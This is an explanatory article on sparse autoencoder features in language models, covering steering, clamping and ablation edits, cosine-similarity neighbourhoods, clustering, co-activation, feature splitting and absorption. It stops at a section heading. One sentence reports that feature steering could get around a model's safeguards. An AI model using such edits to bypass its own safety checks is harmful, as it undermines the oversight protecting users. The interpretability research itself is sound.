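# Neighbouring features in sparse autoencoders: does editing one spill over to the others?

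## What is a feature in a sparse autoencoder, and what does it mean to edit one?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret, called features. One feature might respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to bugs in computer code. Each feature has a direction in the space of the model's activity, which researchers can use to check whether a concept is present or to push the model towards or away from it. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap, some of them heavily, and a push on one feature may also move nearby features.

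### The residual stream and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. Since every layer adds to the same sum, anything a researcher adds at one layer becomes part of the input to all later layers.

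A lot of interpretability research assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the vector extends in that direction. If all these directions had to be at right angles, a vector of 2,000 numbers would have room for only 2,000 concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can get past this limit. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, in one case with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, so they could not all be at right angles to each other.

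This arrangement is called superposition. It causes interference, in which one active feature makes the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference stays low, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is still the standard motivation for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to recover the overlapping directions from the model's activity alone.

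### The autoencoder

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the usual design, which they applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model of the AI company Anthropic. Write $x$ for the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder direction, the vector used to detect the feature, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active by some positive amount. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the active features:

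$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction, which is what feature $i$ contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over many tokens:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily, and so favours explanations that need only a few features. (The length of $d_i$ appears in the second term to close a loophole. Without it, training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction as it was.)

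Other designs differ mainly in how they turn features off. TopK keeps the K largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero. Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the number of features is its width. A wider dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which is known as feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. That leaves a sizeable reconstruction error, $r = x - \hat{x}$, and the effect of an edit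 depends partly on how the researcher handles this error.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how close two directions lie is their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

Two features are neighbours when their decoder directions have high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so their cosine similarity is 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Doubling the length of $b$ would not change the similarity, because it depends only on direction. The vector $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to $a$ and has similarity 0 with it, while $(-1, 0)$ is opposite to $a$ and has similarity −1. A step of length 1 along $a$ is also a step of 0.8 along $b$, which is why editing one feature might affect its neighbours.

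In a crowded region, the best encoder direction for detecting a feature can point well away from the decoder direction that the feature writes. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are decoder directions and that we want a detector for $a$ that does not respond to $b$ at all. The detector must be perpendicular to $b$. The vector $(0.6, -0.8)$ meets this requirement, but its cosine similarity with $a$ is only 0.6.

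Something like this happens in trained autoencoders. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of scientific abstracts. In a dictionary of 9,216 features, a feature's encoder and decoder directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.57. The match tended to be slightly worse for features with a very close neighbour, as the two-dimensional picture would suggest. The exact figure may differ for autoencoders trained on a residual stream.

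### Three ways to edit a feature

The simplest edit is additive steering, which adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha d_i$$

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can research these features, defines steering this way. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, as does Duan (2026) in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. But the size of the edit varies widely. Duan sets $\alpha$ to 1 and edits only the final token. Wu and colleagues scale $\alpha$ to the feature's largest recorded activation and try 14 strengths.

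A second edit, called clamping, fixes the activation at a chosen value $c$, whatever it was before. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation at every token, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping also allows negative values, which the encoder never produces. When they clamped a code-error feature far below zero, the model predicted the output of a buggy program as if the bug were absent. Clamping at around 100 times the maximum usually made models produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

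Getting interesting results typically required setting the feature to values outside the range it reached on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas the model would normally have several related features active together. If so, neighbouring features affect the result of an edit even when the edit doesn't change them.

Ablation is the third edit. It sets an active feature's activation to zero, and does nothing on inputs where the feature was off already.

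All three come to the same operation. O'Neill and colleagues give the proof in an appendix, and it takes two lines. Write $z$ for the list of all activations, $D$ for the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, and $u_i$ for a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Change activation $i$ by an amount $\delta$, then decode:

$$z' = z + \delta u_i$$

$$\hat{x}' = D(z + \delta u_i) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = \hat{x} + \delta d_i$$

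Changing feature $i$'s activation $z_i$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta d_i$ to the decoder's output, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. If we add back the reconstruction error $r$, as Templeton and colleagues do, the model receives exactly $x + \delta d_i$, where $x$ is the original activation vector. Additive steering uses $\delta = \alpha$, clamping the feature to $c$ uses $\delta = c - z_i$, and ablation uses $\delta = -z_i$.

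No other feature appears in this formula, so the edit itself leaves every other activation unchanged, even for features whose directions are close to $d_i$. Spillover can only arise afterwards, when an encoder or a later layer processes the edited vector.

The formula also shows how the three edits differ in practice. With clamping, $\delta$ depends on the input, because the same setting raises the feature where it was below $c$ and lowers it where it was above. Duan chose additive steering to avoid these changes of sign. The formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) passes on the decoded vector without adding the error back, so the model also loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Side effects measured this way combine the effects of the push along $d_i$ and the missing error.

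### Why people edit single features, and how well it works

Editing a feature appeals to developers who want to change one behaviour of a model, such as how often it refuses harmless requests or how much gender bias it shows, without changing anything else. Templeton and colleagues found that steering could change a model's demeanour, preferences, stated goals and biases, and could also get around its safeguards. Duan argues that such an edit is useful only if it is predictable and well contained, and cites earlier work by O'Brien and colleagues in which steering improved the targeted safety behaviour but degraded unrelated capabilities. Researchers usually discover such damage only by making the edit and testing the model on many inputs.

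Researchers disagree about whether these features are useful for steering. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one pulls it down. Sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894, and LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, averaged 0.615. With every steering method they tried, stronger steering always made the model worse at following the instruction.

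Part of the problem was the choice of features. Wu and colleagues relied on automatically generated labels, which they acknowledge were often shallow. Arad and colleagues point out that a feature that responds to a concept in the input may not promote that concept in the output. They gave each feature an output score, based on how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of its associated tokens, and discarded features with low scores. The table shows the benchmark scores for the larger model, Gemma-2-9B.

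| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Autoencoder features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain over the original result was there before any filtering, so other differences in the set-up must account for that part. The filtered average also covers only the features that pass the filter.

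Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering performed about as well as LoRA on several of the forums they tried, but it still fell short of prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful for research than in a product. So as of 2026, editing a well-chosen feature does steer the model, but it somewhat degrades the rest of the model's behaviour. The benchmark measures the size of that degradation but not which other features changed.

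### Four things that "spillover" might mean

People who ask whether an edit spills over can mean quite different things, and evidence about one doesn't settle the others.

- Overlap between directions. This is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions. Anyone can compute it from the dictionary without running the model, and no edit changes it. Overlap is at most a reason to expect spillover.
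- Change on re-encoding. Pass the edited vector through the same encoder again and see which activations differ from before. The answer depends on encoder directions and thresholds, so a neighbour with a heavily overlapping decoder direction may or may not register the edit.
- Change in later layers. The model goes on computing with the edited vector, and a second autoencoder further up can read the result. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Duan steers at layer 8 and counts the features that move at layer 10. Those features belong to a different dictionary, so they are not neighbours of the edited feature in the sense defined above.
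- Change in the output. This means a shift in the model's scores for the next token, or in the text that it writes. A neighbour can register more strongly with no effect on the text, if nothing later in the model makes use of the difference. The text can also change a great deal when no neighbour has moved, because the edited direction acts on the output directly.

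## How does cosine similarity pick out groups of related features?

Researchers group related features by comparing their decoder directions. The simplest method is to list a feature's nearest neighbours. Other methods include mapping the features or sorting the whole dictionary into clusters. All these methods find groups that make sense to a reader, but they define a group differently, and a cosine similarity that is unusually high in one dictionary can be ordinary in another.

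### Nearest-neighbour lists

To list a feature's neighbours, first scale every decoder direction to length 1, so that the dot product of two directions equals their cosine similarity. Then take the dot product of the chosen direction with every other one, sort the results and read the labels of the features at the top. If the scaled directions are the columns of a matrix $\tilde{D}$, one multiplication gives all the pairs at once:

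$$G = \tilde{D}^\top \tilde{D}$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of features $i$ and $j$. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million such pairs.

Templeton and colleagues explored their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in this way, comparing the features' decoder directions. They call the vectors they compared "feature vectors", which they define earlier in the paper as the decoder directions scaled to length 1. They also describe the result as distance in decoder space.

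The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature were for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, which is near the city, were somewhat further away. Features for tourist destinations on another continent, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. Cosine similarity therefore fell roughly as the concepts became less related.

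The neighbourhood of an immunology feature had more internal structure. One group of features concerned weakened immune systems, with a gradual transition to specific diseases on one side and to antibodies and vaccines on the other. A group about immunity in the legal and social sense was far from these. The features around one for inner conflict did not form clear groups, although features for balancing trade-offs were closer to features for legal conflict than to features for guilt and reluctance.

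These neighbourhoods mix features from all three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, which helps show how a concept changes with dictionary width. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. But some of the points around the bridge feature belong to a different dictionary, so they are not its neighbours for the purposes of an edit.

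The evidence here comes from reading the labels in a few chosen neighbourhoods, so it doesn't measure how often the method works. O'Neill and colleagues also used decoder direction to match each feature in a large dictionary to the most similar feature in a smaller one. Many matches were close in meaning, but some features had little in common with their nearest match, either in meaning or in the texts that activated them.

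A list of nearest neighbours is never empty, since even an isolated feature has a nearest neighbour. A neighbour's neighbour may also be nearly unrelated to the original feature. If $a$ and $b$ are 40 degrees apart, and so are $b$ and $c$, each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.77, but $a$ and $c$ can be 80 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.17.

### What a two-dimensional map can distort

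Lists make it hard to see a whole region, so researchers often map the directions onto a plane. Templeton and colleagues used UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points so that linked ones end up close together. Like t-SNE, another popular method, UMAP is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours nearby, which makes longer distances on the plane less accurate.

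A flat map of features has to distort some similarities, because a plane has too little room. Take a central feature whose neighbours each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it and have nothing else in common with each other. Any two of these neighbours then have a similarity of 0.25. Measured in a straight line between the tips of the vectors, each neighbour is 1 unit from the centre and about 1.22 units from every other neighbour. In the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B model, 2,303 neighbours can meet these conditions at once, but on a flat map only two can. Even if the neighbours can be more than 1.22 units apart, only four fit at 1 unit from the centre. The mapping method has to place the rest further from the centre or closer together, which distorts some of the similarities.

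Points that appear side by side on the map are probably close in the original space, though this is worth checking. The width of a gap between two groups and the apparent size of a group are much less reliable, and a continuous spread of features can appear as separate groups. The distance between medical and legal immunity may well be real, but confirming it requires looking up the cosine similarities in $G$.

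### How much similarity would chance produce?

A cosine similarity of 0.3 may sound low, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it is far above what chance would produce. If we draw two directions at random in $d$ dimensions, with every direction equally likely, their cosine similarity averages 0 and has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For Gemma-2-2B, $d$ is 2,304 and $\sigma$ is about 0.021, so nearly all random pairs are within a few degrees of a right angle. A nearest neighbour has a higher similarity than a typical pair because it is the most similar of many candidates. Among 16,384 random directions, a given direction's highest similarity with any other is about four standard deviations, or 0.08.

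Features in trained dictionaries are much more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied two public Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, one four times as wide as the other. For each of 100 features related to refusing harmful requests, they recorded the highest cosine similarity with any other feature and, to measure crowding, the mean similarity with the 50 nearest neighbours. The table compares their averages with the values expected for random directions.

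| | 16,384 features | 65,536 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest similarity, random directions | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Highest similarity, Khan and colleagues | 0.392 | 0.547 |
| Mean over 50 nearest, random directions | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mean over 50 nearest, Khan and colleagues | 0.194 | 0.323 |

In the trained dictionaries, quadrupling the width raised the average highest similarity by 0.155 and crowding by two thirds. If the directions were random, it would hardly change either figure. Layer and model size seem to matter much less than width. Across two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, all with the narrower width, the average highest similarity stayed between 0.368 and 0.400.

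The 100 features are not a random sample. For each dictionary separately, Khan and colleagues ranked features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts than on neutral text, kept the top 300, and then dropped those that barely changed the model's output when clamped. The two columns therefore describe different sets of features. Features about a single sensitive topic could be more or less crowded than average, so the figures for whole dictionaries may differ.

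The baseline is also questionable, because real decoder directions do not spread evenly over all dimensions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) measured the variance of decoder directions for Gemma-2-2B along each of their principal axes (perpendicular axes, ordered from the widest spread to the narrowest). At layer 12, the variance fell roughly as the axis's rank to the power −0.47. A cloud of directions that is stretched along some axes behaves as if it had fewer dimensions, so even unrelated directions have higher similarities than the simple formula predicts.

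We can estimate how much difference this makes. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

$d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals $d$ when all the variances are the same. If the power law held along all 2,304 axes, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would be about 1,200. The standard deviation of the similarities would then rise from 0.021 to 0.029, and the highest of 16,384 similarities would rise from 0.08 to about 0.11. These estimates are rough because Li and colleagues fitted the power law only to the 100 widest axes, and at a different layer from the one Khan and colleagues used. An average of 0.392 is still much too high for the stretched shape alone to explain, so there must be some finer grouping among the features.

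Similarities rise with dictionary width, so a fixed cutoff picks out a different share of features in each dictionary. Suppose we call a feature crowded if its nearest neighbour has a similarity above 0.4. The highest similarities that Khan and colleagues recorded have a standard deviation of about 0.14 in both dictionaries. If they follow a bell curve, about half of the selected features in the narrower dictionary pass the cutoff, against about 85% in the wider one. Taking a fixed number of neighbours doesn't fully solve the problem either, because fifty neighbours are 0.3% of the narrower dictionary but less than 0.1% of the wider one. It is safer to look for the most crowded features within one dictionary than to compare raw similarities between dictionaries.

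### Clustering the whole dictionary

A clustering algorithm sorts all the features at once, and the groups it finds depend on how it defines a group. HDBSCAN, a common choice, defines a cluster as a dense region with emptier space around it. For a decoder matrix, the distance between two features can be 1 minus their cosine similarity. HDBSCAN first finds the distance from each feature to, say, its third-nearest neighbour, which is small in a crowded region and large in an empty one. It then treats features in empty regions as further away from everything than they really are. Next, it links features, starting with the closest, so that groups form and gradually merge. It keeps the groups that last over a wide range of distances and labels everything else noise.

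The user does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance, and the algorithm can leave some features unclustered. But it can join features in a chain, each similar to the next, so two features in the same cluster may have a low similarity to each other.

In informal experiments on public dictionaries, HDBSCAN found a cluster of 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern", "southern" and "western", in a GPT-2 small dictionary for the model's first layer. A later layer had a cluster for the days of the week, which also included a feature for "yesterday", and another for five different uses of the word "side". Most features, however, were not in any cluster. At best, HDBSCAN clustered about 35% of a layer's features in GPT-2 small. For Gemma-2-2B, it labelled more than 90% of features as noise at every layer.

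A feature that HDBSCAN labels as noise can still have a neighbour at a cosine similarity of 0.4, several times the chance level. It belongs to no cluster if the density around it never drops off sharply enough to mark an edge. So HDBSCAN is good at finding a few tight groups, but a noise label is poor evidence that editing a feature will affect nothing nearby.

K-subspace clustering instead assumes that the members of a group all lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane through the origin, even if they aren't close to each other. The vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ share a plane, although their pairwise cosine similarities are 0 or −1. If a model represented the days of the week as points around a circle, days on opposite sides could have low or negative similarity. A neighbour list would then separate them, but K-subspace clustering could keep them together.

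The algorithm is a variant of k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points and repeats. In this variant, the centres are subspaces. Each decoder direction joins the subspace that captures the largest share of it, then the algorithm refits each subspace to its new members, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. The user has to choose the number of groups beforehand, and the algorithm puts every feature in a group, even if it fits none of them well.

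In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) used this method to divide the 16,384 features of a Gemma-2-9B dictionary at layer 20, once into 512 groups and once into 768. He was looking for groups in which the model might represent a mixture of several possibilities, such as whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Such mixtures would form a simplex (a triangle for three possibilities, a tetrahedron for four), with pure cases at the corners and uncertainty between them in the interior. After fitting simplexes to the activity of each group, Levinson kept 13 clusters of 4 to 26 features. When he repeated the procedure on random groups of the same sizes, only three passed.

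A group of features can look like a triangle even if the model doesn't use the triangle for anything. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's position within the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster did. Five of the 13 clusters passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three random groups did. (The caption of his results table says that one random group passed in the interior, but neither the figures in the table nor the text supports this.)

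That comparison is weaker than it looks, because there are only three random groups. If we picked three of the 16 clusters at random, all three would have failed about 29% of the time. The earlier contrast, with 13 real clusters against three random ones, is better evidence that the decoder matrix contains low-dimensional groups. The clusters are also hard to interpret. A language model labelled the corners in repeated trials, and Levinson rated only one cluster's labels as highly consistent. That cluster, which concerned the style of a text, failed the prediction test. Two clusters passed both near the corners and in the interior, but one had a low consistency rating and the other a medium one.

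An HDBSCAN cluster consists of features linked by high similarities, so a push along one feature is likely to be partly a push along some of the others. But a k-subspace cluster can contain features at right angles to each other, and a push along one of those doesn't change the component along the other.

### Do features that lie close together also occur together?

Researchers can also group features by co-activation, their tendency to be active on the same inputs. Measuring co-activation requires running the model on a large body of text. It doesn't use the features' directions, so it provides an independent check on the groups found by cosine similarity.

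Li and colleagues made this comparison for a dictionary of about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features were active in each block. They counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block, even if they were never active on the same token. This definition favours features that share a topic or document type.

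To score each pair they tried five measures and got the best match to the geometry from the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{N n_{ab} - n_a n_b}{\sqrt{n_a n_b (N - n_a)(N - n_b)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of blocks, $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of blocks in which the first and second features are active, and $n_{ab}$ is the number in which both are active. Suppose each feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If the features were unrelated, we would expect them to share 10 blocks, which gives a phi of 0. If they share 50, phi is 0.44.

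Li and colleagues then used only these scores to split the features into a few large groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English lobe divided into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. On a t-SNE map, each lobe occupied its own region.

Their statistical tests used the original directions, so the results do not depend on the map. In the first test, they clustered the features a second time, by cosine similarity, and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels. In the second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on features left out of training. It outperformed the same classifier trained on random directions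 by 74 standard deviations.

These figures show that the relationship is almost certainly not a coincidence, but they don't measure its strength for any particular pair. With thousands of features, even a very small tendency can be highly statistically significant. Suppose every direction in the code lobe has a component of 0.1 along some shared direction, directions in the other lobe have none, and everything else about them is random. Two code features then have an average cosine similarity of 0.01, which is half the chance standard deviation and too small to notice in a single pair. But a classifier that had learned the shared direction could assign about 99% of features to the right lobe. So features in the same lobe can be nearly perpendicular, in which case sharing a lobe is no reason to expect spillover between them.

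A smaller analysis in the paper's appendix is more relevant to close neighbours. Li and colleagues computed phi between each feature and its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, then did the same for randomly chosen pairs. Pairs with higher cosine similarity had higher phi coefficients, though this relationship was weaker at the model's first layer than at layer 12.

They also looked for finer patterns, such as the parallelogram that the directions for man, woman, king and queen would form if the step from man to king were the same as the step from woman to queen. Their first search, among the decoder directions, found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activity at an early layer and found that irrelevant properties, mainly word length, were distorting the shapes. Removing the directions for those properties made the parallelograms much clearer. Cosine similarity can be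 distorted in the same way, because it counts all shared components equally, including those unrelated to meaning.

O'Neill and colleagues grouped features by co-activation, using dictionaries trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. For each pair of features, they counted the abstracts on which both were active and divided by how often one of them was active. They kept only the strongest links needed to connect the features in a tree, and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. This produced "feature families", typically of five to seven features, with a broad parent and several narrower children.

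In a table of co-occurrence counts, the members of a family form a block. Pairs within a block occurred together about 2 to 8 times as often as pairs outside it, depending on the dictionary. But most pairs within a block rarely or never occurred together. In the smallest astronomy dictionary, a parent occurred with its children about 11 times as often as the children did with each other.

The same team reportedly found no meaningful block structure in the decoder matrix. If so, features that are regularly active together don't necessarily point in similar directions, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues.

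- Method. A lobe contains thousands of features and a family about six. A faint shared component is easy to detect across thousands of directions, but it would be invisible as a block in a table of cosine similarities. A family is also held together by its parent, so even if parent and child were similar, there would be little reason to expect a filled block.
- Data. O'Neill and colleagues had one vector for each abstract, whereas Li and colleagues had one for each token. The abstracts also came from only two fields, so there was no divide as broad as the one between code and English.
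- Dictionary size. O'Neill and colleagues used dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 features, somewhat smaller than the one that Li and colleagues studied. Since crowding increases with width, blocks might be harder to see in small dictionaries. Within their own results, the co-occurrence blocks were actually weakest in the largest dictionary, but that dictionary also allowed four times as many features to be active at once as the smallest, which would blur the blocks regardless of width.

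The difference in method is probably the most important of these, because it would produce the apparent conflict even if both teams had studied the same dictionary. Neither team applied the other's clustering method to its own features, so the effects of data and size are still unknown.

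## Why do some features lie close together, and do they mean similar things?

Features in a trained dictionary are much closer to their nearest neighbours than would be expected by chance. Much of this closeness comes from the training objective, which rewards dictionaries in which several features include the same direction. Features that share a direction often have related meanings, though there are clear exceptions. Retraining with a different random seed also changes many features and therefore their neighbours.

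### Feature splitting

Suppose a model represents each day of the week as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. One vector, $w$, is shared by all the days, and the other is specific to the day, such as $m$ for Monday. The table compares three dictionaries on the token "Monday". The penalty is the sum of each activation times the length of its decoder direction, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

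| Dictionary | Active features | Penalty | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One feature for all weekdays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A weekday feature plus a specific feature for each day | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One complete feature for each day | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The third dictionary has a lower loss than the second for any $\lambda$, and it uses seven features instead of eight. Compared with the first, it adds $0.41\lambda$ to the loss but removes an error of 1, so its loss is lower unless $\lambda$ is large. A narrow dictionary may have room for only one weekday feature, but a wider one can lower its loss by splitting that feature into seven.

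The day features are neighbours because each contains $w$. Monday's decoder direction is $(w + m)/\sqrt{2}$, which has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with $w$. Any two day features have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found this split in GPT-2 small. They trained eight dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features. One weekday feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to features for individual days in the 49,152-feature dictionary, plus a few that covered several days. The weekday feature pointed roughly towards the average of the day features, as in the example.

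To trace features across dictionary sizes, they compared each feature in a wider dictionary with the most similar decoder direction in a narrower one. If the similarity was above 0.7, they treated the feature as a version of one already in the narrower dictionary. Otherwise they called it novel. To check this rule, they added the 1,536 features of their second-smallest dictionary to the smallest, one at a time. Of the 657 novel features, 628 improved the reconstruction. Of the other 879, 598 made it worse, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

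Cosine similarity is a reasonable guide to whether two dictionaries contain the same information, but Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The cutoff is also almost exactly the 0.71 similarity in the weekday example, so a day feature with slightly more specific content than shared content would count as novel, even though it came from the same kind of split.

Family trees built this way can also be inconsistent. O'Neill and colleagues matched features in their smallest dictionary to features in their largest, once directly and once through a medium-sized one. If features split cleanly, both routes should lead to the same set. Some sets agreed perfectly, but nearly all of these had three features or fewer. For the rest, the overlap was generally between 0 and 0.6.

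Features can split even when there is no finer structure to find. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found at least ten features for a single yes-or-no property, active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that such features play different roles in the model, so a group of close neighbours may reflect distinctions that the model doesn't make.

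### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the broad feature stays in the dictionary but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. A narrower feature fires there instead and carries the broad meaning as well as its own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes absorption from splitting by the sets of inputs involved. In splitting, several narrow features jointly cover the old broad feature's inputs, with almost no overlap. In absorption, the broad feature fails to fire on some inputs of a narrower concept that its own concept fully contains.

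Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and reproduced it in a toy model. They generated data from four perpendicular directions and trained a dictionary with four features. When the directions appeared independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then changed the data so that direction 1 appeared only when direction 0 did, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. The feature for direction 0 stopped firing whenever direction 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the feature for direction 1 became a mixture of the two directions.

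In their survey, Shi and colleagues use a construction they credit to Chanin and colleagues to show why training favours this. Let $a$ be the broad direction and $b$ the narrow one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1.

$$e_{\text{broad}} = a - \delta b, \qquad e_{\text{narrow}} = b$$

$$d_{\text{broad}} = a, \qquad d_{\text{narrow}} = b + \delta a$$

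When both concepts are present, the input is $a + b$. The broad feature's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the narrow feature's is 1. The decoder therefore produces $(1 - \delta)a + b + \delta a$, which equals $a + b$ for every $\delta$. When only the broad concept is present, the reconstruction is also perfect. The penalty, however, falls as absorption increases. The survey shows this for the plain sum of activations, and it also holds for the length-weighted penalty used here:

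| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | Broad feature's activation | Penalty | Decoder similarity | Encoder similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

With full absorption, the narrow feature's decoder direction contains equal parts of $a$ and $b$. Scaled to length 1, it is $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, so its cosine similarity with each is 0.71. The model stores the two concepts at right angles, but their features in the autoencoder are only 45 degrees apart.

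The calculation shows that the penalty falls along this one path, but not that training always ends there. In a real model, the mixture can also be much less even. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and ablating that feature on the word badly damaged the model's ability to name its first letter.

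Researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on labelled examples to find the model's direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's, but the "short" feature made up the difference by activating about five times as strongly. The part of its decoder direction perpendicular to the probe's direction is about eight times as long as the part along it.

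A similarity of 0.12 is well above chance but far below the average of 0.392 that Khan and colleagues found between features and their nearest neighbours, though they measured a later layer. So absorption can create close neighbours, but it can also put part of a broad concept into a feature too dissimilar to appear in a list of close neighbours.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. This would fit with the increased crowding Khan and colleagues saw in a wider dictionary. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the broad feature doesn't activate at all and a single narrow feature clearly activates in its place.

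### Near-duplicates

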